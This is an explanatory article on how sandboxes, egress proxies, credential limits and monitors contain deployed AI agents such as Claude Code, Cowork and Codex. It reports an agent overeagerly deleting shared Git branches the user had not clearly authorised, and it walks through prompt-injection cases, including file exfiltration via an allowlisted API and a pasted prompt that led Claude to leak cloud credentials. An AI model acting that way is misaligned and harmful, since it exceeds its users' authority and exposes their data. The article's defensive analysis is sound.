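# Sandboxing and real-time monitoring of deployed generative AI: how the controls work and how well they work

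## How a deployed model acts and where controls sit

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of text, images or code and produce new material of the same kind. Companies deploy them as chat assistants, as parts of other software and increasingly as agents. An agent is a generative model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. Training shapes what a model tends to write and do but doesn't guarantee how it will behave in a particular case, so companies add controls that work while the model is in use. Some controls restrict what the agent can reach. The best known is the sandbox, an environment where software outside the model limits access to files, processes and networks. Other controls, called monitors, examine a model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions for signs of harm.

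### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text. It runs on the provider's servers, usually behind an API, an interface through which other programs send it text and get text back. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

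*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and the user's message, and sends it to the server. The server converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for fragments of text), the model generates more tokens, and the server converts those back into text. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or send an email. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of rounds.

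During a task, a model receives all new information through other programs and can act only by sending requests for other programs to carry out. Checks can be placed at each of these points, but the company that wrote the harness does not control all of them. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and one form of code execution on its own servers, and usually finishes these operations before the customer's application receives anything. A customer can inspect calls to its own tools before running them, but for the provider's tools it must either rely on the provider's checks or leave the tools switched off.

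### What the sandbox encloses

A sandbox usually holds only the code that the agent runs, on a laptop or a rented server, while the model runs in a data centre elsewhere. So cutting off the sandbox's network access does not stop the model from generating the next command.

The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which covers the company's hosted agent service, describes a first design that put the harness, the sandbox and the session (the full record of one agent's messages, tool calls and results) in a single container. Code written by the model ran next to the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then separated the parts. The harness now calls the sandbox from outside, like any other tool, and generated code cannot reach the credentials.

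Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, went through a similar change for the sake of reliability. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the harness at first ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the whole product froze whenever the machine failed to start. The company moved the harness out and left code execution in. It judges the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and networks that the agent's code can reach. One advantage of the old arrangement was that no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant exceptions.

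A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and so do local servers that add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The sandbox is also off until the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the equivalent documentation for Codex, describes one that is on in the default mode and extends to any program a command starts. But Bolin notes that MCP servers in Codex also have to provide their own guardrails.

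### One request, followed through

Programmers use Git, a version-control program, to keep parallel lines of work called branches. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, and others are on a shared server, where colleagues depend on them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select among them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

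A text filter could act first. The provider can pass both the request and the model's reply through a classifier, a model that assigns an item a score or label such as harmful or harmless. That achieves nothing here because the request is innocent.

The agent then reads files in the project. Isolation determines which files its commands can open, and can keep stored passwords out of reach. The contents of those files become part of the model's input, so they should also be checked for planted instructions at this stage. In Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for human approval with automated checks, Anthropic scans tool results and adds a warning to any that look suspicious before the model receives them.

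The agent needs a network connection to list the shared branches, and also a credential if the project is private. An egress control, a rule enforced outside the sandbox on what traffic may leave it, can restrict connections to an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuse all others. But the agent can't do its job unless the Git server is on that list, and the connection it uses to list branches can also carry a request to delete them.

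Restricting the agent's credential allows finer control. Anthropic's *How we approach security* states that Claude Code sessions running in the company's cloud can push changes only to the branch they are working on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how this works. The Git program inside the sandbox holds a restricted credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks both that credential and the content of the request before attaching the real credential. Because Git deletes a remote branch through a push, this rule should stop the agent from deleting anyone else's branch, whatever its reason for trying. An agent on a developer's laptop may instead hold the developer's own Git credentials, in which case this limit does not apply.

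The deletion command the model has written is only text until it runs, so a fixed rule, a classifier or a person can still allow or block the tool call. Anthropic designed its classifier to block this one because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

Session review covers more than a single command. Read together, the request, the listing and the deletion show that the agent responded to a loosely worded request by deleting branches on a shared server. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that checks the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and that can pause the session and alert the user. Human responders are the last control. For its Astra model, OpenAI has monitors read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and trigger a security response that can interrupt high-risk activity.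 Responders who learn of the branch deletion after it has run can withdraw the agent's credential and, if someone still has a copy, restore the branches.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by where the harm starts. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. External attackers work through the tools, files and networks the agent uses. Their main method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the model reads to divert it from its user's task. This works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Attackers can also target the harness or the proxy by conventional means.

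The branch deletion could come from any of the three. In the logged incident, it was model misbehaviour of a kind Anthropic calls overeager: the agent was trying to help and went past what the user had authorised. If a resentful employee had told the agent to delete a colleague's branches, the same command would be misuse. If a project file had contained a hidden instruction for agents to delete them, it would be prompt injection. The proxy that restricts pushes works identically in all three cases. A monitor that compares actions with the user's request is well suited to catching overeager agents and injections, but poorly suited to catching a user who asks for the harm outright.

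An internal exercise in February 2026 shows how the categories overlap. A researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine-looking steps included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker's instruction came through the legitimate user, so a classifier that judges actions by the user's wishes had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work in such a situation. That may be slightly too strong, because a classifier can also apply rules that the user cannot override. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had put sending secrets to outside parties in a category that its classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. This rule still depends on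 the classifier recognising that an action would send secrets out.

### Limits and monitors

If a credential never enters the sandbox, no command there can send it out, whether the command comes from a user, an attacker or the model acting on its own. This kind of limit does not depend on recognising harm, so it holds whatever the model tries, provided it works as designed. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, while a proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Exceptions also weaken a limit. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may by default ask to run it again outside, and a permission rule, a classifier or a user who may be tired then decides. Anthropic offers a strict setting that removes this retry.

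Limits also apply regardless of context, so a ban on deleting remote branches blocks even a user who wants them deleted. A monitor can use context to allow the deletion, but it catches only some harmful cases and stops some harmless ones.

The timing of a monitor's verdict matters as much as its accuracy. A blocking monitor holds back text or actions until it reaches a verdict, so every check adds delay and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. An after-the-fact monitor can take longer and use later events as evidence, but it cannot prevent what it finds. That may be tolerable if a deleted code branch has a surviving copy, but much less so if a password has been sent outside the company.

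Another reason to inspect tool results live, according to Anthropic, is that once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. This is true if the log records only calls, but a session record that also keeps tool results would still contain the planted text.

Providers combine the two kinds of control. For Astra, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection and threat disruption. A monitor that can pause a session is a hybrid because it can stop the next step but not those that have already run.

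### Four measures

Suppose that a monitor examines 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1%. More than half of the flags are therefore false even though the false-positive rate is 1%, and precision falls further if harmful items become rarer while the monitor stays the same.

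The catch rate is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires knowing about the harm that the monitor missed. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the classifier caught 83% and missed 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. On 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, the false-positive rate was 0.4%. Because the two rates come from separate collections, calculating precision would also require an estimate of how often agents attempt overeager actions in ordinary use.

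A person who approves or refuses each command is also a monitor, and their catch rate can be measured in the same way. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in promoting auto mode, and the testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code at risk, which may well have made them careless. The company also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts in everyday use. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and the share of dangerous commands that users catch can't be calculated without counting how many of the prompts were dangerous.

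## Isolating the code that an agent runs

Isolation fixes in advance which files, programs and networks an agent's code can reach. If a command cannot do much damage within those limits, nobody needs to approve it. Following one operation through each of the four main designs shows how they differ.

Suppose an agent writes a script that tries to open the user's SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other computers. The script cannot read the disk directly, so it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel follows the file's path folder by folder and checks whether the script has permission. If it does, the kernel returns a number that the script uses in later requests to read or write the file. A script normally runs with its user's permissions, so on an unprotected laptop it can read the key.

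### Process sandboxes and containers

A process sandbox runs the script on the user's machine but restricts what it can do there. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the script inside namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of programs its own view of the system. Some folders in that view are read-only, and others can be missing. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework gives the kernel a set of rules for checking each request. Any program that the script starts inherits these restrictions. With both tools, the machine's own kernel enforces the restrictions, so an attacker needs either a bug in that kernel or a gap in the rules to escape.

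Two major coding agents leave such a gap for reading by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory but can read almost the entire computer, including the folders for SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user adds those folders to a list of denied paths. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can also read files almost anywhere by default. So in both products the script can read the key, and only the limits on network access keep it from sending the key elsewhere. Anthropic promised when it launched its sandbox that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", but this is true only if the user doesn't open a network route out. Isolation also does not change what the harness sends to the model, so if the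 script prints the key, the key goes to the model provider as part of a tool result.

A process sandbox does not start a second operating system, so it adds little delay and needs almost no extra memory. Anthropic calls the slowdown minimal. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does watchman, a file-watching program that some JavaScript tests use. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs unless the user adds an exception.

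A container also relies on namespaces and on the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on. But it starts with its own bundle of files, whereas a process sandbox starts with the user's machine and takes access away. Other folders become visible inside the container only when someone mounts them. When the script tries to read the SSH key, the kernel looks in the container's own home directory, which doesn't contain the key.

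An attacker can get out of a container through a bug in the shared kernel or a careless mount. Mounting the Docker socket, a channel for sending instructions to Docker, is a well-known example of a careless mount, because a program that can reach the socket effectively controls the host. Developers have a reason to mount it, since coding agents often need to build and run their own containers. The alternative is to run a second copy of Docker inside the container, but Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) warns that this takes elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation.

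*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) describes the traditional trade-off between isolation and overhead. Containers start fast and use little memory, but their isolation is weak because they share a kernel. Conventional virtual machines have separate kernels and strong isolation, but they start slowly and use a lot of memory. gVisor and microVMs are both designed to provide stronger isolation than containers with less overhead than conventional virtual machines.

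### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the script's system calls and carries them out with its own code, written to behave like Linux, so the script has far less direct contact with the host's kernel.

In gVisor's original design, the Sentry could not open files on the host. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes a separate process called the gofer, which runs outside the sandbox. The Sentry sent the gofer each request to open a file, and the gofer checked the request before opening the file. Google Cloud explains that gVisor could then read and write the file directly. The developers split the work because the Sentry runs so close to untrusted code that they assume an attacker may take it over.

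Each request to the gofer took time, and older versions of gVisor made one for every folder in a path. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined file opening as one of gVisor's overheads. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) announced a new default that lets the Sentry open files in the container's filesystem itself. The Sentry now decides which files to open, among those the host's kernel allows it to reach. With or without Directfs, the agent's code can't reach the SSH key unless someone has mounted the folder that holds it.

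To reach the host, an attacker would need a flaw in gVisor's Sentry and then a way past the host kernel's limits on the Sentry's process. Becoming root, the account with full administrative rights, does not help much. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run an agent's container as root and explain that root inside gVisor does not have those rights on the host.

The extra kernel uses memory and adds steps to system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes this overhead as inherent to the design, unlike weaknesses that further work can reduce, such as a less efficient network stack. In benchmarks from 2020, ordinary containers started and ran applications up to five times faster than gVisor, but those tests predate gVisor's direct file access.

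Compatibility is a harder problem, because gVisor's developers have to reproduce decades of Linux behaviour. The largest test comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding test cases both in ordinary containers and in gVisor, then used AI agents to analyse the cases whose results differed. The table gives pass rates for four of their ten test sets and for all ten together.

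| Test set | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| All ten sets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The engineers attribute failures in about 1.7% of all cases, or roughly 1,300, to gVisor incompatibilities that they have since resolved. A few faults accounted for many of the failures. For example, gVisor lacked a system call for copying parts of files, so any program that made that call got an error. gVisor also overwrote data that Linux leaves unchanged, which sent tmux, a program that manages terminal windows, into an endless loop that used 96.6% of a processor core.

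Other failures only looked like incompatibilities. One Android app build kept failing in gVisor because two of its steps interfered with each other, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls made the interference more likely but did not cause it.

Overall, gVisor scores slightly higher than the ordinary container. It can't be more compatible with Linux than Linux itself, so the difference is probably noise from unreliable tests. Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness. That is fair for these test sets, but they found the bugs and measured the repairs on the same cases, so untested projects may well expose more bugs. Two of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 still failed in gVisor after passing in the ordinary container.

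### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, called the guest. The hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machine, uses processor features to keep the guest separate from the host. A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the simulated hardware so that it starts faster and uses less memory. The best known is Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code in its cloud.

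Inside a microVM, the script's request goes to the guest's kernel, which searches a virtual disk. That kernel controls whether the script may open a file, but it can reach only files that the host has put on the disk or shared. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls everything in the microVM, but would need to exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor or the host software that supports it, to get the SSH key.

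Programs in a microVM use a real Linux kernel, so they should meet few of the incompatibilities that Tencent found in gVisor, and an agent can run Docker safely inside. But the host has to start that kernel and set memory aside for it. It is also harder to find servers that can run microVMs. Tan and colleagues say microVMs need bare-metal servers (physical machines rented whole), and they preferred gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. However, some cloud providers allow one virtual machine to run inside another, so microVMs don't always need bare-metal servers.

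Firecracker has no native support for macOS or Windows, where many developers work. Docker therefore wrote its own software for creating microVMs on macOS, Windows and Linux. It claims that they start fast enough to leave no trade-off, but gives no start-up times. Attackers have also tested new isolation code much less than established hypervisors. Docker's *Architecture* says that these sandboxes persist until the user removes them. This saves setting up the environment again, but anything harmful that an agent installs is still there in the next session.

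Adding a kernel can increase the amount of the host kernel's code that runs. In measurements from 2020, gVisor and Firecracker both caused substantially more of the host kernel's code to run than native Linux did, much of it in different branches of the same functions. The amount of code that runs doesn't show how much of it an attacker could exploit.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates code in three products. It chose each design based on where the code runs and how well the user can supervise it.

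On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a filesystem that lasts only for the session. Users don't have to approve commands, and the code cannot touch their computers. The main danger is to other customers and to Anthropic's systems, so most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services. A temporary filesystem is acceptable for a chat service, but a coding agent needs the developer's real project and tools.

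Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because developers can usually judge a shell command, but within weeks users were approving prompts without much attention. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, which suits developers because it starts quickly and leaves their own files and tools in place. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without a prompt.

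Anthropic says that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure first appeared in its October 2025 announcement and was based on internal usage. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's later account gives the number of users, the period or the kinds of work involved. Anthropic's engineers may also have projects and settings that suit the sandbox unusually well. The figure measures interruptions and doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts could make users read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic reports no test of that.

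Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot tell whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic concluded that its isolation could not depend on their judgement, so it put Cowork in a full virtual machine using Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only two folders on the host: the workspace the user selects and one for Claude's settings. Six mechanisms isolate it, and two of these operate outside its kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

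The workspace is still exposed, because Cowork has to work on real documents. Anthropic offers three ways to mount a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. With the third, the agent can edit a set of reports but not delete them, though it could presumably still overwrite their contents. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may mount.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine because the whole product froze whenever the machine failed to start. An agent running outside can keep talking to the user and help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated, and some needed programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Moving these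 servers gave up more protection than moving the agent loop, because the virtual machine no longer limits them at all.

### How Codex compares

OpenAI also uses a process sandbox on developers' machines, but switches it on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit files in folders under version control, presumably because the user can undo changes there, and using read-only mode elsewhere. In the cloud, Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages.

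Users can turn off the Codex sandbox by choosing full access. OpenAI has removed that option for its own use of Codex. Its managed settings permit only read-only mode and the mode that allows writing in the workspace.

Windows took much more work because it had no close equivalent to Seatbelt or bubblewrap. According to Wiesen, OpenAI rejected three existing mechanisms. AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they will need, but a coding agent may start almost any program. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the developer's files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity labels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files, would have let every low-trust program on the computer change files in the project folder.

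OpenAI's first design gave the sandbox its own identity, with permission to write in the workspace. When a sandboxed program tried to write to a file, Windows checked that both the user and this identity had permission. This worked well for files, but the network restrictions, which Wiesen calls "advisory", relied on settings that a program could ignore. The current design runs commands under separate Windows user accounts, so that firewall rules can apply to the agent without blocking the developer's network access. Setting it up requires administrator rights.

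### Gaps in practice

Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and it may not run even when a developer enables it. Anthropic says that if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A setting can instead prevent Claude Code from starting in these cases. The default keeps the product usable on more machines, but a developer who misses the warning may believe that the sandbox is working.

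OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a stricter choice for macOS, where Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the selected policy. On Linux, OpenAI says that if bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled helper and shows a warning at start-up. It may also fall back on Landlock, an access control built into the Linux kernel, and it refuses any policy that it cannot enforce with Landlock. Protection on Linux is less uniform than on macOS because its strength depends on how the user's system is configured.

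Even a working sandbox may cover only part of the agent. In Claude Code, file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) all run outside the command sandbox. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop. Companies can make the sandbox compulsory, but developers can still exempt commands from it. In Codex, app connectors and browser control also have separate rules.

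Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate program that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to everything in the session.

A harmful file can also take effect later. Git can automatically run scripts called hooks when a developer saves or merges work. If an agent changes a hook from inside a sandbox, the hook may run outside it the next time the developer uses Git. Codex makes a project's Git directory read-only by default for commands in the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks changes to the project's hooks, but its coverage depends on the operating system. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the protected paths once, at launch, so the list omits any project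 that the agent downloads during the session. Anthropic tells users that after an unattended run on Linux, they should review anything the session created.

Claude Code has also run untrusted code before its controls took effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such vulnerabilities through its disclosure programme. In the simplest one, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a hook. When Claude Code started up, it read the settings and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The sandbox would not have helped, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything from a project's settings. In its account, Anthropic does not mention any attacks that used these flaws or say how long they had existed.

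Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. Software that shares a folder with a virtual machine has to check that each requested path lies inside that folder. If it checks the path before following links, a link inside the folder can lead to a file outside it, so the software must find the link's real destination first. Anthropic presents this as a hazard for anyone building such a system and reports no incident in Cowork.

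Isolation can also hide activity from defenders. Many companies install endpoint-security software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of attack. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software detected the virtual machine as a single process and could not inspect what happened inside. For now, Anthropic addresses this by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A security team can use those logs to reconstruct what an agent did, but its usual software will not catch a harmful program while it runs inside the virtual machine.

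## Limiting networks, credentials and tools

Limits on files and limits on network traffic each fail without the other. If the network is open, a command can upload any file it can read, which in Claude Code and Codex includes the user's SSH keys by default. If an agent can write anywhere on the disk, it can change a file that will later run outside the sandbox, such as the script that runs whenever a terminal window opens, and that script can connect to any address. Anthropic therefore tells developers who loosen one limit to check that they haven't undone the other. For example, permission to write to a folder of installed programs can let an agent use the network.

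### An outgoing request

A command running in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which it contacts over a local channel. If the command tries to download a software package, the proxy checks the package server's host name against an allowlist, which starts out empty. If the name is listed, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. If it isn't, Claude Code prompts the user to approve or refuse the new domain, unless the company has chosen a setting that blocks unlisted domains automatically. Any program the command starts is restricted in the same way, so a script can't avoid the proxy by launching another program.

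Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt it. The proxy reads only the host name that the program supplies, so it can detect that a command is connecting to github.com, but not whether the command is downloading a library or uploading the user's files to a stranger's project. Anthropic also warns that code may be able to supply an approved name and still reach a different host.

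A company can instead use a proxy that decrypts traffic. It poses as the destination, using a certificate the company has installed in the sandbox, and opens its own encrypted connection to the real server. It can then read the full address, credentials and content of each request, keep a log, and apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a site but refusing uploads. However, some command-line tools fail on macOS behind such a proxy unless the user weakens another part of the network isolation. The proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it worth attacking.

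### The approved domain in Cowork

Someone outside Anthropic found a way to get files out of Cowork through a domain on its allowlist. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so the proxy allowed traffic to api.anthropic.com. But that API also accepts file uploads, and it stores each file in the account whose key comes with the request. In the case Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the uploads because their destination was on the allowlist.

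Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to do everything that anyone can do through that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. The entry for its API, which was there so that Cowork could reach the model, also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Any service where strangers can open accounts and receive data carries the same risk, including most code-hosting and file-storage sites.

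The repair was a second proxy that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its own servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. The repair covers only Anthropic's API, so a company that approves another service where anyone can open an account needs a similar rule for that service. Anthropic does not say how long the flaw existed, how long the repair took or whether any attacker used the flaw.

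### Credentials with narrow rights

Cowork's session token would also give a thief less access than the user's password, and for a shorter time. The user's credentials stay in the keychain, the host system's password store, and never enter the virtual machine. The token has fewer rights than the user and belongs to one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's access.

Claude Code on a laptop is less strict. Commands in its sandbox inherit environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep passwords for cloud services in these variables, and denying access to the folders for SSH keys and cloud credentials doesn't protect them. A separate setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the variables, but the user has to turn it on.

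Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still use it. If a proxy attaches the real key to each approved request, the agent can do whatever the key and the proxy's rules permit. The key's permissions therefore matter as much as where it is stored. Anthropic says it is still working out whether an agent should have its own identity or act with the user's permissions. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the person it works for, and logs can record its actions separately from that person's. An agent that inherits the user's permissions is easier to set up, but if it works for an administrator, it has that administrator's permissions.

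### When the user pastes the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee received a prompt by email, presented as an ordinary request for a small favour. The prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because every run used this same prompt, the result doesn't show how often such prompts succeed in general.

Checks based on the user's intent could not help because the employee had unknowingly asked for the transfer. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would also have carried it out.

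Limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the theft, but Claude Code's sandbox does not fully apply either by default. Commands can read the credentials file, and when one tries to reach an unknown domain, the sandbox only asks the user, who in this attack has already agreed to run the instructions. To guard against this kind of attack, a company would have to block access to the file and choose the setting that refuses new domains without asking.

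Anthropic's staff then posted the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might find the instructions there. The staff added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if any agent picked up the text.

### Permissions on tools

For tools that run outside Claude Code's command sandbox, the main fixed limit is a permission rule that allows or refuses a call before it runs. The company that supplies a tool can also limit what the tool does. For example, Anthropic says a company can let far more agents read a database than write to it. A read-only tool can't damage the records, but it can still pass private data, or text with planted instructions, to an agent that also has a way to send messages. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, calls the combination of private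 data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he cites the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with consequences.

Approval can also go out of date, because the operator of a remote tool, such as a hosted MCP server, can change what it does at any time. With a tool installed on their own machine, a developer can read the code and pin its version. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and test them on invented data first. Such a test would catch a tool that is already harmful, but not one that its operator makes harmful later.

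Even a trustworthy tool can return malicious content. A GitHub connector may pass every security check and still load a project description that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Classifiers can scan tool results for such instructions, but they miss some.

### Following the data

Permissions on whole tools are coarse, because an agent allowed to send email can normally send anything to anyone. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a finer method in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record whenever the agent calls a tool.

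CaMeL builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. It never reads what the tools return. To extract something from an email or a web page, the program calls the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, ordinary software outside both models, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

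Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program is already written, but they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL adds labels.

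The interpreter gives every value two labels: its sources and the people who may read it. A value that the program computes from two others, *a* and *b*, carries the sources of both and only the readers they have in common:

sources = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)  
readers = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Before each tool call, a short policy function inspects the labels of the arguments and allows or denies the call. Bob's address comes from an email, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the reminder unless the address is already known or the user approves it.

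### A policy for a support agent

In an invented example, a shop's support agent can read customer records and send email. A staff member tells it to answer ticket 512. The privileged model turns that instruction into a program that fetches the ticket, fetches the record for the ticket's customer number, has the quarantined model draft a reply, and sends the draft to the address in the record. The interpreter labels the values as follows.

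| Value | Sources | May be read by |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | Ticket system | Customer, staff |
| Customer's message | Customer | Customer, staff |
| Record, including address | Shop database | Customer, staff |
| Draft reply | Customer, shop database | Customer, staff |

The policy needs two rules:

1. The agent may read a record only if the customer number comes from the ticket system.
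2. The agent may send an email only if the address comes from the shop database or a staff member, and the recipient is among the permitted readers of the text. Otherwise a staff member decides.

The ordinary reply meets both rules. If the message contains hidden text asking for another customer's record to be sent to an outside address, the program still won't include that step, because the privileged model that writes it never reads the message. If the program took the reply address or the customer number from the message, the source of that value would be labeled "customer" and the call would be blocked.

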